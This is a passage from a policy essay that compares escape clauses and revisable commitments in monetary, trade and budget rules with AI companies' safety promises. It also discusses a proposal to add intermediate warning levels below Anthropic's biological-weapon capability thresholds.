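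The escape clause works if the penalty is between $2 million and $20 million. Below that range the organization pays whenever it is tempted, and above it the promise is as rigid as one with no escape clause. Lohmann's scheme therefore depends on setting the penalty precisely. Mihov and Sibert object that no government can do this, or define a phrase such as the "extreme economic circumstances" in which the British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England. They prefer a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. New members who are inclined to allow inflation have a reason to resist small temptations, because doing so earns them a reputation for firmness, but they will still respond to a large shock.

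A more serious problem is that the same penalty for abandoning a commitment can produce two different outcomes, depending on what people expect (Obstfeld 1991, *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*). In the economist Maurice Obstfeld's model, a government fixes its exchange rate but can devalue if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raise unemployment and give the government a stronger reason to devalue. In one outcome of an example he gives, the government devalues 13.5 percent of the time and does better than with a permanently fixed rate (a loss of 1.90 on his scale, against 2.16). In the other, it devalues 44.6 percent of the time and does worse than with a fixed rate, with a loss of 2.65.

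A safety promise could fail in the same way, because expecting a company to use its escape clause can help cause it to do so. Engineers who expect this have less reason to finish the safeguards the company would need at the threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready when the model reaches the threshold, a halt would be long, so the company uses the clause.

An outside check can reserve an escape clause for real emergencies without anyone having to set the perfect penalty. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, consider someone who knows more than the rule-maker but always wants to spend more. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets that person spend freely up to a limit and exceed it only when an audit confirms the need. World trade rules have this form, according to Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*. A government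 may set any tariff below its agreed cap but must show special circumstances before exceeding it.

Germany tightened the escape clause in its budget rule in 2010. The government could previously exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", but can now do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside its control. Parliament must approve both the exception and a repayment plan. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals also has a fairly precise condition, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition holds.

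#### A strict promise or a revisable one

Lohmann's result is an argument against unchangeable promises, even enforceable ones. Anthropic's critics were right that its promise to pause had not bound it, but a completely binding promise could have been harmful in an emergency.

A promise that the company can easily revise is hardly better than free choice. The company could make revision harder by publishing each change six months before it takes effect and keeping the old rule for models already in training. In the example, the index rises by only 0.2 in that time, so a company that saw its threshold approaching could not avoid it with a last-minute rewrite. The company would need a separate clause for emergencies that couldn't wait, and an outside body to confirm that an emergency was real. Current laws in California, New York and the European Union require notice only after the change.

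A delay on rule changes would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for six months, but the company has to accept that to make its promise believable. The delay would also fail if nobody objected to the company ignoring it. Monk (2017), in *The dominant discourse of central bank independence*, argues that a central bank is easy to override whenever the public doesn't support its policy, regardless of the law. Monk's evidence concerns inflation, but a delay in an AI company's policy would depend on public support at least as much, because the company's board could remove the delay itself.

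### Warning levels for biological weapons

A June 2026 proposal would keep Anthropic's two biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would track a particular obstacle to making a weapon, based on measures such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much an expert has to correct its work. If a model reached a level, the company would have to apply specific protections it had chosen before seeing the results.

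The proposal responds to Anthropic's practice of defining thresholds by an end result. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could take a team all the way to a weapon, so the company has to infer this from partial evidence. It needs good evidence about every stage to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but missing or weak evidence about a single stage is enough to conclude that it has not. According to the proposal, this will bias judgments toward "not crossed", even among people acting in good faith.

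A warning level set below the final threshold can be easier to judge than the threshold itself. Suppose a novel weapon requires six separate abilities, and the evidence makes it 80 percent likely that the model has each one. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that the model has all six is only 26 percent (0.8⁶), so an honest assessor would call a crossing unlikely. But the chance that it has at least three is 98 percent, so the assessor could confidently report that it has passed a warning level set at three.

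Yet the 26 percent figure is unbiased if a weapon needs all six abilities. It leads to inaction only if someone has to prove that the threshold has been crossed. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a 26 percent chance would have been far too high to rule out a crossing, so the company would have had to act. The bias toward inaction therefore comes from combining a threshold defined by its end result with a requirement for proof before acting, and changing either one would reduce it.

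The record of 2025 fits this explanation. Companies defined most of their thresholds by end results that year too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced early warnings, or said they could not rule out a crossing, and strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had already dropped the rule on doubt when it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, and it still restricted the public version. These few decisions can't prove which cause matters more, but they show that companies can act early even with thresholds defined by end results.

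Google already uses something close to the proposed levels. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models respond to dangerous biology requests, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction but not the critical level. Google added precautionary protections for that model and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also below the critical level. An intermediate level is therefore workable, although Google's general policy may have prompted the protections as much as the alert did.

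The proposal does not specify where to set the levels, which is the hardest part. Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so a level based on those would take effect immediately and provide no further information. A large laboratory trial is more informative but takes over a year. A measure between the two might be the average number of critical failures in protocols that experts write with a model's help, which was 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic regards an average of 1.8 or more as ruling out the danger, so it could, for example, require extra protections if the average fell to 4 and stricter ones if it fell to 3.

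Numerical thresholds for biological risk would be somewhat arbitrary. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold from expected harm and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. The Frontier Model Forum has described an emerging industry consensus on one core biosafety threshold, but not on a series of levels leading up to it. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if it triggers a response that imposes little burden, because a mistake then does little damage. It would be harder to defend if it triggered a ban on most biology questions, which would also affect legitimate researchers.

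The company would still need a burden of proof if it added levels. If the average fell to 4.2 with a margin of error of 1, it would again have to decide whether the model had reached the level at 4. But it could err on the side of caution more easily than at CB-2, because doing so would commit it only to a modest precaution and would not require it to declare that its model could replace some of the world's rarest experts.
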